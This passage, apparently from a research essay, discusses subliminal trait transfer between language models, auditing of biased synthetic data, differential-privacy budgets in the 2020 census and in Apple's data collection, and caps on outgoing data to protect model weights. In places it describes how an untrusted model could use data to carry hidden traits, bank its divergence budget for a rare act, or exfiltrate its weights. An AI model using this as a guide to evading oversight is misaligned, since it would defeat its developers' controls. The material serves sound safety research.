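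Reading single replies wouldn't reveal the bias either. About 66% of the biased model's replies would contain at most one favoured number, compared with 74% of the neutral model's. Someone who knew the favoured numbers would have to judge each of these replies slightly more likely to come from the neutral model.

The total could in principle be much smaller. If ordinary data produced an owl-preferring student once in 1,000 training runs and the teacher's data produced one almost every time, the dataset would need to contain at least about 6.9 nats of evidence, the surprisal of a one-in-1,000 event. That is about 0.0007 nats per reply. Real training is unlikely to use the evidence that efficiently.

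An auditor can look for the bias by pooling examples. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) measures how much a suspected instruction raises the average log-probability of a dataset's replies, then does the same for 20 neutral sentences of the same form. It flags the dataset if the suspected instruction scores more than three standard deviations above the neutral ones. As with other biases spread across many examples, the auditor has to know which one to test for.

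The auditor also needs accurate probabilities. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that likelihood scores from a base model revealed hidden aims, but that treating these scores as log-ratios overstated the evidence. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that screening the data before training missed traits tied to a single word, but that an audit of the trained model could recover them. In those tests, no audit of the trained model detected a broader behaviour that wasn't tied to a single word.

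### How much data, and which models

Datasets often contain 10,000 replies, but that size doesn't guarantee an effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen students, the rate at which the students named owls rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points between runs.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends heavily on the training setup. LoRA is a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the trait usually passed on best with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same standing instruction as its training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instruction.

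Calling the effect an "artifact" is probably too strong, since Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model while training all its weights. They also tested whether the teacher and student need a common origin. In this table, a student counts as a success if it prefers the target animal more strongly than every control student does.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successes (percentage points) |
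|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually tiny. The gains vary widely, though, and one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points.

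Liu and colleagues found a similar drop among larger models. With Qwen as both teacher and student, 45.2% of the student's valid answers were malicious. In all six pairings of different models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the average was below 1%. The Llama student hardly picked up the behaviour from its own family either, so its low rates are weak evidence about whether the behaviour passes between families.

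### Choosing examples instead of writing them

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, passed on traits by selecting examples from a public dataset rather than having a teacher model write them. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For each example, they calculated how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" would strengthen a teacher model's preference for the preferred response. They removed examples that mentioned the animal and kept the roughly 70,000 highest-scoring examples that remained.

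When the same OLMo model was both teacher and student, the student mentioned the target animal in 29.9% of its answers to questions unrelated to animals. When a Qwen model chose the examples, the figure was 3.2%. Other traits passed more easily between model families. Some students learned to answer in a language that the researchers had filtered out of the data, even when the teacher came from a different family.

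In another test, the researchers told the teacher model to be an evil ruler and kept 28,361 of 660,355 examples. Three larger student models trained on these examples then gave evil answers to a question about ruling a kingdom. At their peak during training, they gave such answers about as often as the same models did when given the evil instruction directly, or more often.

No individual example is altered beyond being cut short, so a limit on how the responses were written would miss this bias completely. A limit on the dataset would have to count the selection. Compared with a random draw from the full pool, a random draw from the selected examples has a divergence of

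ln(660,355/28,361) ≈ 3.1 nats.

This selection works like a quantilizer that keeps the top 4.3% of the pool. If the examples were independent draws, the total would be about 89,000 nats.

Selecting training data can change a model's traits even when the data are random numbers. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to predict uniformly random numbers, without a teacher model. They changed the models' stated favourite animals by choosing which numbers the training would ignore. The most effective numbers differed between models, and Long and Paulo describe the results as preliminary.

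### What a limit on the dataset has to count

A cap on the whole dataset's divergence would limit the effect no matter how the student was trained. With a cap of 0.02 nats, for example, the probability of getting an owl-preferring student could change by at most ten percentage points. Spread over 10,000 replies, that cap allows 0.000002 nats per reply, about a ten-thousandth of the amount in the illustration, so the replies would be almost indistinguishable from the neutral model's.

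The count has to include every reply that ends up in the same training set, no matter which copy wrote it or which account requested it, as well as any selection made afterwards. Repeating the same replies during training doesn't add to the count, although Tang and colleagues found that longer training can strengthen the trait. The cap limits how much bias the data can carry, and the training procedure determines how much of that bias the student picks up.

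The calculation assumes that the student sees only the teacher's sampled replies. In some forms of distillation, the student instead receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. One sampled reply gives almost no evidence of a tilt from 0.5 to 0.501, but the probability shows it directly, so a cap on the divergence of sampled replies doesn't give the same protection. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

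Measuring the divergence also requires a neutral reference. If the trait comes from an instruction, the operator can run the same model without it. If the trait comes from training, the operator needs a trusted earlier version. That version may differ from the teacher in many harmless ways, and those differences also use up the budget.

Another option is to limit what the student learns. Liu and colleagues penalized movement in the direction of a known trait during training, which cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. A general KL penalty achieved the same reduction but lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' method requires someone to name the trait first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that searches for the direction without this information, then removes that direction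 from the weight updates. In its tests, this reduced the trait while maintaining performance on the intended task.

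## Privacy budgets: the 2020 United States census and Apple's data collection

Capping a training set's total divergence requires keeping count of everything that goes into the set. People working on privacy protection have kept similar counts since 2008, when the US Census Bureau first used differential privacy for a public data product. They call the permitted total a privacy budget. It limits leaks of personal information rather than bias, but most of the arithmetic is the same.

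### What one record can change

Suppose a statistics office publishes counts from a confidential file and adds random noise so that nobody can work out a single person's answers. Differential privacy is a standard for how much the noise must hide. It compares two files, x and x′, that differ in one person's record. As Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) explain in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, a publication method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of files and every set E of possible results,

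P(M(x) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in E) + δ.

When δ is zero, the privacy guarantee caps max-divergence at ε nats. The reference distribution describes what the office might have published if it had replaced the person's record with a default one. Readers can still draw conclusions about a person from facts about a group, such as the average age in a neighbourhood, but they learn little that depends on that person's own record.

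The δ term allows rare exceptions. An office could publish one complete record, chosen at random from N, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, so offices choose a δ below 1/N.

Either file can be x, so the log-ratio must stay between −ε and +ε. The limits on quantilizers and best-of-n selection only stop outputs from becoming too likely. Differential privacy also stops them from becoming too unlikely, which greatly affects how the losses add up.

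### A million releases at 0.001 each

Under the basic composition rule, the limit on total privacy loss is the sum of the limits for each release, called epsilons. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) applies this rule to independent queries. A million releases with an epsilon of 0.001 each add up to 1,000 nats, a limit so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The same is true of a million AI outputs if each is held to 0.001.

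The actual leak is usually much smaller than the worst case. Suppose someone answers the same sensitive yes-or-no question a million times, using a random device each time to decide whether to tell the truth. With ε = 0.001, each answer is true with probability 0.50025. A true answer adds 0.001 to the total log-ratio and a false one subtracts 0.001, so the total would reach 1,000 only if every answer were true. On average, true answers outnumber false ones by only 500, so the average total is 0.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.

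Advanced composition turns this cancellation into a general rule. For n releases with the same ε, and leaving a probability δ for unusually revealing results, the total is at most

ε√(2n ln(1/δ)) + nε(e^ε − 1).

The first term covers random variation and the second covers the average. For a million releases at 0.001 and a δ of one in a million, the terms are 5.26 and 1.00, so the total is about 6.3 nats. An event's probability can then rise by at most a factor of about 520, plus one in a million. Even this bound is somewhat loose, because the log-ratio in the example exceeds 5.3 only about once in a million times. Someone who starts with even odds would guess the secret correctly about 69% of the time.

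| Releases at 0.001 each | Basic rule | Advanced rule, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,167 |

The random variation grows with the square root of the number of releases, but the average grows in direct proportion to that number, so the average eventually dominates. The advantage over the basic rule also disappears when each release leaks a lot. At ε = 1, the second term alone is 1.7 nats per release, compared with 1 nat under the basic rule.

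Without the lower limit of −ε, there may be no negative log-ratios to cancel the positive ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.999 drops the worst 0.1% of the reference's outputs and raises the probability of the others by 0.1%, except possibly for one on the cut-off. Each output with a raised probability has a log-ratio of +0.001, so a million of them add up to about 1,000 nats. For the advanced rule to apply to an AI system, the operator must therefore also limit how far the system can lower any output's probability, which prevents it from dropping bad outputs.

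A coordinated bias can still do harm despite the smaller total. If each of a million ballot answers has an ε of 0.001, the probability of "yes" can rise from 50% to about 50.05%. That adds an average of 500 "yes" votes, or one standard deviation, so "yes" wins about 84% of the time.

### Budgets that add exactly

The advanced rule is awkward when releases have different epsilons, and applying it repeatedly to intermediate totals makes the bound looser. Privacy researchers therefore often keep their accounts in Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

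D_α(P‖Q) = ln( Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

It approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and max-divergence as α grows without limit. Rényi differential privacy sets limits at particular orders and adds them up order by order. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Abowd and colleagues used for the census, uses one number, ρ, for all the orders:

D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ρα for every α above 1.

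The ρ values of successive releases simply add. A release with a pure guarantee of ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2, so the million releases have a total of at most 0.5. At the end, the office can convert the total back with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which gives 5.8 nats here, slightly better than the advanced rule.

A limit on ρ also limits KL divergence, but it is stricter about rare events. The system described earlier, which raises an act's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Its divergence of order 2 is 13.8, so its ρ is at least 6.9.

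Bell-curve noise fits this accounting particularly well. If one person can change a count by at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ρ = 1/(2σ²). A standard deviation of 10 gives a ρ of 0.005. If an office publishes the same count a hundred times, with fresh noise each time, the total ρ is 0.5. A reader who averages the hundred figures reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1, the same as in a single figure published with a ρ of 0.5.

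### Spending that depends on earlier results

Composition theorems normally let an analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but they require the analyst to fix the privacy parameters in advance. In practice, analysts often use those answers to decide how much of the privacy budget to allot to the next question. Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this situation in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016).

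Before each release, a privacy filter checks whether the new loss would take the total over a preset limit, and if so, blocks the release. Anchored decoding software similarly never lets a token use more divergence than the remaining allowance. A privacy odometer reports a running upper bound on the loss so far, without a preset limit, and the analyst can stop at any point.

*DDUO* (2021) notes that the basic rule still holds when the parameters are chosen along the way, because a sum of worst cases remains a valid bound whatever the order or the reasons for each choice. The advanced rule is harder to preserve. The filters of 2016 matched it only up to constant factors, while *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gives filters that essentially match it, along with better odometers.

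Odometers still have to be slightly more pessimistic than filters, because an odometer's reading must hold at every moment, even if the analyst stops when the results are unusually revealing. In the example of a million answers, the total log-ratio finishes more than two standard deviations above its average in about 2.3% of cases, but its random part climbs that high at some point in about 4.6%. Rogers and colleagues proved that no valid odometer can avoid extra pessimism of this kind.

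One way to build an odometer is to run a set of filters with different limits and report the smallest limit that the privacy loss has not exceeded. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that the readings are somewhat coarse because the number of filters is finite.

Several analysts may also question the same data at once, each using answers from one session to choose questions in another. With pure guarantees, the losses still add. Each session's answers depend only on the data, that session's history and its own noise, so the probability of everything the analysts see is a product with one factor per session. Changing one person's record multiplies or divides each factor by at most e^ε, using that session's ε. Haney and colleagues (2023) extended filters and odometers to simultaneous sessions with adaptively chosen parameters.

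A real system also needs a single reliable record of the remaining privacy budget. If two programs both read that 1 nat remains and each uses it before recording the use, the system exceeds its budget by 1 nat. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the amount before it releases anything, or give each program its own share in advance.

### Billions of noisy counts in the census

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010, it protected the census mainly by swapping some households' records between places. As the privacy blogger Ted explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables fairly easily. The Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that prevented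 this attack.

The software for the 2020 census added noise to counts at six levels: the country, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. It then corrected the noisy counts from the national level down, using each level's corrected counts as constraints on the next, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) describes. The corrections turned fractions and negative numbers into valid counts and made the levels consistent. The software then wrote a file of artificial records, which the Bureau's ordinary tabulation system used to produce the tables.

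Processing the noisy counts uses none of the privacy budget, for the same reason that users' reactions add nothing to an AI system's divergence. This let the Bureau clean up the figures without further privacy loss, as long as it used only the noisy counts.

The first tables, which states use to draw voting districts, covered 5,892,698 blocks and 2,016 combinations of housing type, age group, ethnicity and race, or almost 11.9 billion counts at the block level alone. Changing one person's record changes at most two of these counts, the one the person leaves and the one the person joins. Noisy counts of other people reveal nothing about that record, so the budget didn't have to cover 11.9 billion separate leaks.

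A committee of senior Bureau staff, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, set the total privacy budget, ρ, and divided it among geographic levels and types of question. For a given total, a larger share for one question leaves less for the others, and halving a question's share makes its noise about 41% larger. Drawing districts requires accurate race and ethnicity data for blocks and block groups, while annual population estimates depend more on age data for counties. According to Abowd and colleagues, the committee generally asked for the smallest privacy loss that met a minimum standard of accuracy, rather than the most accuracy within a fixed loss.

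### A total that kept growing

The Census Bureau raised the total privacy-loss budget to meet its accuracy standard. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* gives the redistricting target: in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of its original value at least 95% of the time. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports that the Bureau did more than 600 test runs before raising the budget for its April 2021 trial data. The Bureau raised it again in June (Census Bureau, 2021).

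| Version | ε for persons | ε for housing units | Sum | Factor allowed by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four trial releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| April 2021 trial release | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million |

Most of the last increase in the privacy budget went to total population and to race by ethnicity at the block-group level and above, according to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

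A factor of 330 million looks like no protection. Steven Ruggles, a population researcher at the University of Minnesota, told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as "pointless". According to the National Academies' report, it is hard to know how much protection people actually get at such values.

The privacy loss looks smaller in the Bureau's own accounts, which it kept in ρ. Abowd and colleagues report a final setting of ρ = 2.63. With a δ of one in ten billion, which the Bureau used in public presentations, this converts to an ε of about 18.2. The official figure of 19.61 is higher partly because it adds two separate epsilons by the basic rule.

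Since ρ also limits KL divergence, the noisy counts provide at most 2.63 nats of evidence about one record on average, which typically multiplies an attacker's odds by at most about 14. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and has narrowed the remaining one to two equally likely versions. With bell-curve noise and ρ = 2.63, the attacker picks the right version at most about 87% of the time. This is modest protection against an unusually well-informed attacker, but an epsilon of 19.61 on its own would allow the attacker to be nearly certain.

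Later publications added to the privacy loss. The same committee chose the settings for a detailed file on demographics and housing, which the Bureau planned to publish in May 2023. The Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* explains that the combined ρ of all the releases represents the overall protection.

The Bureau published some statistics exactly, outside the privacy budget. These were the populations of the states, which determine their number of seats in Congress, and of the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, along with the number of homes in each block and the number and type of its prisons, dormitories and other group residences. Abowd and colleagues explain that exempting a statistic is mathematically equivalent to allowing it an infinite privacy loss, and they leave these statistics out of their accounting. The total of 2.63 therefore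 covers only the statistics to which the Bureau added noise.

### Complaints about accuracy

Noise that hardly affects a city's statistics can badly distort a village's. The California Department of Finance notes that users of the early trial data found significant distortions in small areas and in statistics on race and ethnicity.

Some of the distortion came from the corrections. If a block has no residents in some category, its noisy count is as likely to be negative as positive. The published count can't be negative, so the software raises the negative values and the average ends up above zero. For example, if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, replacing negative values with zero would give empty categories an average of 0.8 people. The software also has to match the area's total, so other counts must fall. Abowd and colleagues say controlling such errors was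 the hardest part of building the system.

Researchers also disagreed about how the method would affect voting districts. Kenny and colleagues concluded in a study that it would harm redistricting and the analysis of voting rights. The government cited two replies to the study in a court filing, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement* (2021). Sam Wang and Ari Goldbloom-Helzner urged scepticism about the study's dramatic claims until it had passed peer review. A group of computer scientists and Google privacy experts wrote that the study made a common but serious mistake.

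The government submitted the filing in a lawsuit by Alabama, which wanted to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting data. The Bureau released the data anyway in August 2021.

Older methods had also changed the data, but users couldn't measure by how much because the Bureau had to keep the details of its swapping secret. With differential privacy, the Bureau could publish the program and the amount of noise, as long as it kept the random numbers secret. According to Ted, this openness contributed to the backlash, because demographers could no longer ignore the errors in the figures.

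### Lawsuits and a ban on noise

In September 2025, plaintiffs represented by America First Legal, which Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, filed another lawsuit in Florida. The suit challenged the Bureau's privacy methods and its way of counting people in dormitories, nursing homes and similar places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). The Associated Press' *GOP effort to add House seats in Florida through census lawsuit* (2026) reports that a three-judge court dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, but let the plaintiffs amend it.

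The amended suit focused on imputation, the practice of filling in missing answers from other information. In July 2026 the court dismissed it for good, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Straight Arrow's *GOP takes fight to overturn Florida's 2020 census to Supreme Court*. In October the government asked the Court to uphold the dismissal. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* lists two questions, one about the plaintiffs' right to sue over imputation and one about the deadline, and neither concerns differential privacy.

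The political campaign against the method was more successful. In October 2025, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that a "privacy" formula had miscounted 14 states and given Democrats extra seats. The claim was false, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets. Ruggles told Talking Points Memo that neither differential privacy nor swapping could have affected this allocation (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*).

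On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department banned added noise in all new statistical products of its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026) requires the agencies to normally use coarsening, such as rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges, and allows them to withhold figures as a last resort. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the order gave no reason, but that Census Bureau officials have said publicly that noise erodes trust because advanced techniques are hard to explain.

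The permitted methods have no comparable way to add up leaks. Suppose an office rounds to the nearest ten, and a count is 15 with one person's record and 14 without it. The office publishes 20 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the divergence is infinite. This may be harmless if nobody knows the other 14 people, but the protection then depends on what readers know. Withheld figures have a similar weakness. Abowd and colleagues point out that learning one missing value can let an attacker work out many others.

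John Abowd, who was the Bureau's chief scientist under Trump and Biden, told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the data (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, carried by Montana Public Radio, 2026). He expects most political mapmakers to find the resulting redistricting data unusable. According to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), even critics of the 2020 method are deeply concerned about the ban.

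The 2020 data remain as published. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) sets out plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its large annual survey, the American Community Survey, by 2029. The survey's 2025 data came out at the end of October 2026, six weeks late, and as of November the next release had no date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. A new administration could still revoke the ban before the 2030 census.

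In July 2026, the government added political appointees to the committee that set the 2020 budget and made one of them a co-chair, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee* reports. The committee's new charter also drops the requirement to reject political influence. The ban doesn't appear to have gone through the committee's usual review. Whoever has authority over a privacy budget can enlarge or abolish it, even if it is mathematically sound.

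### Apple's daily allowance

The Census Bureau sees everyone's answers and adds noise before it publishes anything. For some data that users agreed to share, Apple chose in 2016 to have each device add the noise before sending anything, so even Apple doesn't receive the exact data.

Having people randomize their own answers requires less trust but adds much more noise. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question with ε = 1. If each person randomizes their answer, the estimated number of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of about 30. A trusted office that adds noise once, to the total, can reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4.

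Apple didn't publish its privacy parameters, so outside researchers took the software apart. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the program's code, configuration files and database, then changed settings to see how they affected its reports. They found that single items had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in the range that academic work typically uses. The daily allowance was much larger:

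| Type of data | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The software added to the allowance every day and carried over any unused amount. Someone who used no emoji for 20 days built up an allowance of 20. If that person then typed two emoji in each of ten languages on one day, the device would send ten of them in one day's report and ten in the next.

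The permitted total was therefore 16 nats for each day since the user agreed to take part. After a year it was 5,840 nats, which allows a factor with 2,537 digits. Actual losses were smaller, because the tested Mac version didn't yet collect links into apps. The researchers put the realistic maximum at 6 nats per day on those Macs and 14 on iPhones with iOS 10.1.1.

The software had several safeguards. If someone raised an item's ε above 2 in the settings, the software replaced that value with 1 and effectively kept the item out of reports. It also never included more than 40 records of one kind in a report. But anyone with administrator rights could edit the balance in the database. Twice in about six months, the researchers saw the balance jump for reasons they couldn't explain.

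Apple could also change the limit on privacy loss without telling users. In reports from a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found that the daily limit had risen by at least 29. The ε for each emoji had doubled to 2, reports could include up to ten emoji of each type, and the system had started collecting data about the websites users visited.

At the time, Apple had said publicly about the budget only that it restricted the number of submissions in a given period, left out identifiers and periodically deleted data from its servers. If Apple can't tell which reports come from the same person, it can't combine a year of that person's data, and the sum of 5,840 greatly overstates what it can learn. The researchers considered this possibility worth studying. But in that case the protection comes from the missing identifiers and Apple's handling of the data, which the privacy budget doesn't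 measure.

Repeated reports reduce privacy when they are linked and concern the same fact. In a simplified example, a device reports once a day whether its owner has a certain habit, with ε = 1, so each report has a 73% chance of being true. After 21 days, the majority of the reports is right about 99% of the time. Apple's reports encode many possible words or emoji, so these percentages don't apply to its system.

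### What a reset does

A daily budget of K nats that resets every day adds up to K × D nats over D days. Each day's guarantee still holds, but it covers only what that day's releases reveal. In effect, the reset changes the protected unit from a person to one day of a person's data. That may be enough for a fact about a single day, such as a visit to a clinic, but it gives much less protection to a lasting fact that leaves traces every day, such as a chronic illness.

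The same applies to a limit on an AI system. Suppose the ballot assistant answers a million people a day, and its operator limits the KL divergence to 2 nats. If that limit covers a whole year, an adversary can gain at most about 19,000 extra "yes" answers among 365 million. If the limit resets every day, the adversary can gain up to 1,000 a day, or 365,000 over the year. This raises the maximum effect on the year's overall majority from 2 standard deviations to 38.

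A budget that renews daily also makes rare acts easier. With 2 nats a day, a system could have up to about an 8% chance each day of performing an act that has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference. At that rate, if it has a new opportunity every day, the chance that it acts at least once in a month is over 90%. If unused divergence carries over, as Apple's allowance did, the system can save for 14 days and then perform the act with certainty, which takes 27.6 nats.

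An operator can justify resetting a budget when the harm from one period can't combine with the harm from the next. For example, a budget for each ballot measure could end when voting ends. Resetting on a calendar date or at the start of a new conversation doesn't ensure that the harms stay separate.

### A trusted mechanism and an untrusted model

In the census, the people querying the data might be hostile, but the program that adds the noise is trustworthy. It draws its random numbers as specified and applies the same method whatever the data contain. With an untrusted AI system, the possible adversary is the system that writes the outputs. As with the copies that shared a secret bit, an operator can therefore trust the recorded total only if separate software measures the divergence and draws the outputs.

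The Bureau also knows how much of its privacy budget a release will use before publishing it. That amount depends on how much noise is added and how far one record can change the count, and the Bureau can calculate both without assuming anything about what readers already know. For an AI system, the amount of budget an output uses depends on the reference's probabilities in that exact context, after everything the system has already produced. For a text model, software can compute these probabilities by running a trusted model alongside it. The calculation is much harder for an agent that uses other programs, because its choice of files or the timing of its actions can also carry information. A cap on outgoing bits, such as one meant to stop the theft of model weights, works without a reference, but it doesn't measure bias.

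It is also easier to define what to protect in a census. The unit is one person's record, and any given record has no effect on most of the 11.9 billion block counts. But an adversary that wants to influence an election can use its answers to every voter, so all those answers count toward the same total. Queries from users who pool their answers to recover a copyrighted text also share one total.

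Finally, a statistics office can stop publishing once it has used up its privacy budget. It plans a limited set of tables and tests different settings in advance. A public AI service keeps receiving questions, and its operator can't predict how many there will be. When a filter reaches its limit, the service could switch to the trusted reference, as long as the switch doesn't depend on the untrusted model. The service would then keep running, but without the abilities that made the untrusted model worth using.

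## Caps on total outgoing data to protect model weights

AI developers have begun capping outgoing data to protect model weights from theft. Such a cap only requires counting the bits an adversary can choose.

### What b bits can do

Suppose an adversary inside a data centre can send one of 2^b possible messages to someone outside. Now let a random number generator pick the message instead. Whichever message the adversary would have sent, the generator picks the same one with probability 2^−b, so every outcome keeps at least 2^−b of its probability. Turned round, this gives

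P(outcome, adversary's choice) ≤ 2^b × P(outcome, random message).

A cap of b bits is a max-divergence limit of 0.69 × b nats, with the generator as the reference. A random message contains no information about a secret, so its receiver can guess n secret bits correctly only with probability 2^−n. The cap lets an adversary raise that probability by a factor of at most 2^b, to 2^b/2^n. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for model weights. An adversary can extract a random 128-bit encryption key with probability at most one in 268 million under a cap of 100 bits, but can extract it every time under a cap of 128 bits.

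Each new message multiplies the number of possible sequences the adversary could send, so the bits add, as entropies do under the chain rule. The count must include everything the adversary can choose, such as the length, order and timing of replies. For example, a free choice among eight moments to reply adds three bits.

The factor 2^b holds only if the cap limits the number of possible messages. A cap on average entropy guarantees less. Suppose a system sends a 1,000-bit secret one time in 1,000 and the same fixed message the rest of the time. Its entropy is only about 1.01 bits, but that one message reveals the whole secret. KL divergence and max-divergence differ in the same way.

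### Half a day or eight days

Model weights are far larger than most secrets. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up one terabyte. A cap on total outgoing data can therefore allow a lot of ordinary traffic and still stop anyone from copying the weights quickly.

How quickly depends on what the operator counts. Suppose a service sends out a trillion tokens a day in responses of 500 tokens:

| Counted bits per token | Bits per response | Days until the total equals the weights |
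|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 400 |

A token's raw size is roughly 16 bits, which is enough to number 65,536 different tokens. If only about 1 bit per token is unpredictable, the same traffic takes eight days to match the size of the weights.

A cap on the size of each response gives little protection. An 8,000-bit response could hold only a billionth of the weights, but the service sends two billion responses a day. To keep a month's total below the size of the weights, the operator would have to limit each response to about 133 bits.

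The operator can count each token as 1 bit, the measured entropy of normal text, only if something enforces that limit, either by compressing the text before it leaves or by rejecting tokens that the model should not have produced. Otherwise, each token is still sent as 16 bits, and an adversary that controls the server can use all 16.

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) guess that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights are about as large. A cap on raw traffic would then delay theft of the weights by about a day. A commenter estimates that the weights and each data centre's daily output are both 1 to 10 terabytes. The cap also has to be higher than average traffic to allow for busy hours. If it is twice the average, an adversary who fills the spare capacity needs only half as long.

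A thief could also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this could shrink them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, so the operator has to base the cap on the compressed size. In the illustration, compression cuts the eight days to between two and twelve hours.

### Compressing the replies

Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes splitting the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model, while the outer one connects to users and holds only a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. The inner centre compresses each reply using the weaker model's predictions, and the outer centre uses the same predictions to decompress it.

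A text to which the weaker model gives probability Q compresses to about log₂(1/Q) bits, which is its surprisal in bits. Predictable words cost almost nothing. The average cost is

entropy of the strong model's text + KL divergence from the weaker model,

with both terms in bits. If the outer centre also supplies the random numbers for sampling, Redwood Research suspects that the cost comes down to the KL divergence alone. The cap on outgoing bits would then work much like a deployment budget with the weaker model as the reference. Prompts, rejected drafts and private reasoning add nothing to the count as long as they stay inside.

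The post's optimistic guess is 0.1 bits per token. It also estimates that a developer's best model will write about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. At 0.1 bits each, a trillion-parameter model could write 80 trillion tokens before the total matched the size of its weights. A model writing a trillion tokens a day would reach that in 80 days, so a lifetime cap looks too strict for a heavily used model. Redwood Research gave the plan a 25% chance of making theft impossible, at fairly low cost, without breaching the building's physical security, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

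The measured gains from compression are smaller. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, lossless compression lengthened the time needed to send out the weights from one day to about five, and to about ten when the researchers adapted the compressing model to the subject of the text. A small file gets much less protection. For a private 100-megabyte add-on to a public model, behind a server that sends out a gigabyte a day, the same methods lengthen the time from 2.4 hours to between half a day and a day.

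Since a daily cap resets, an adversary who goes unnoticed for long enough can still collect all the weights. The delay is useful if the developer detects the theft before the copy is complete, or if the model is out of date by then. Redwood Research also suggests reordering the model's internal components at intervals, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Pieces copied on different days would then not fit together without further work, which gives the developer a better reason to reset the cap each period.

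Counting outgoing data is easier than tracking a KL budget, because one meter can cover every copy of the model behind a cable without interpreting the data. The post recommends several independent meters, plus a cable that physically can't carry the weights out quickly.

### Checking that the model wrote the output

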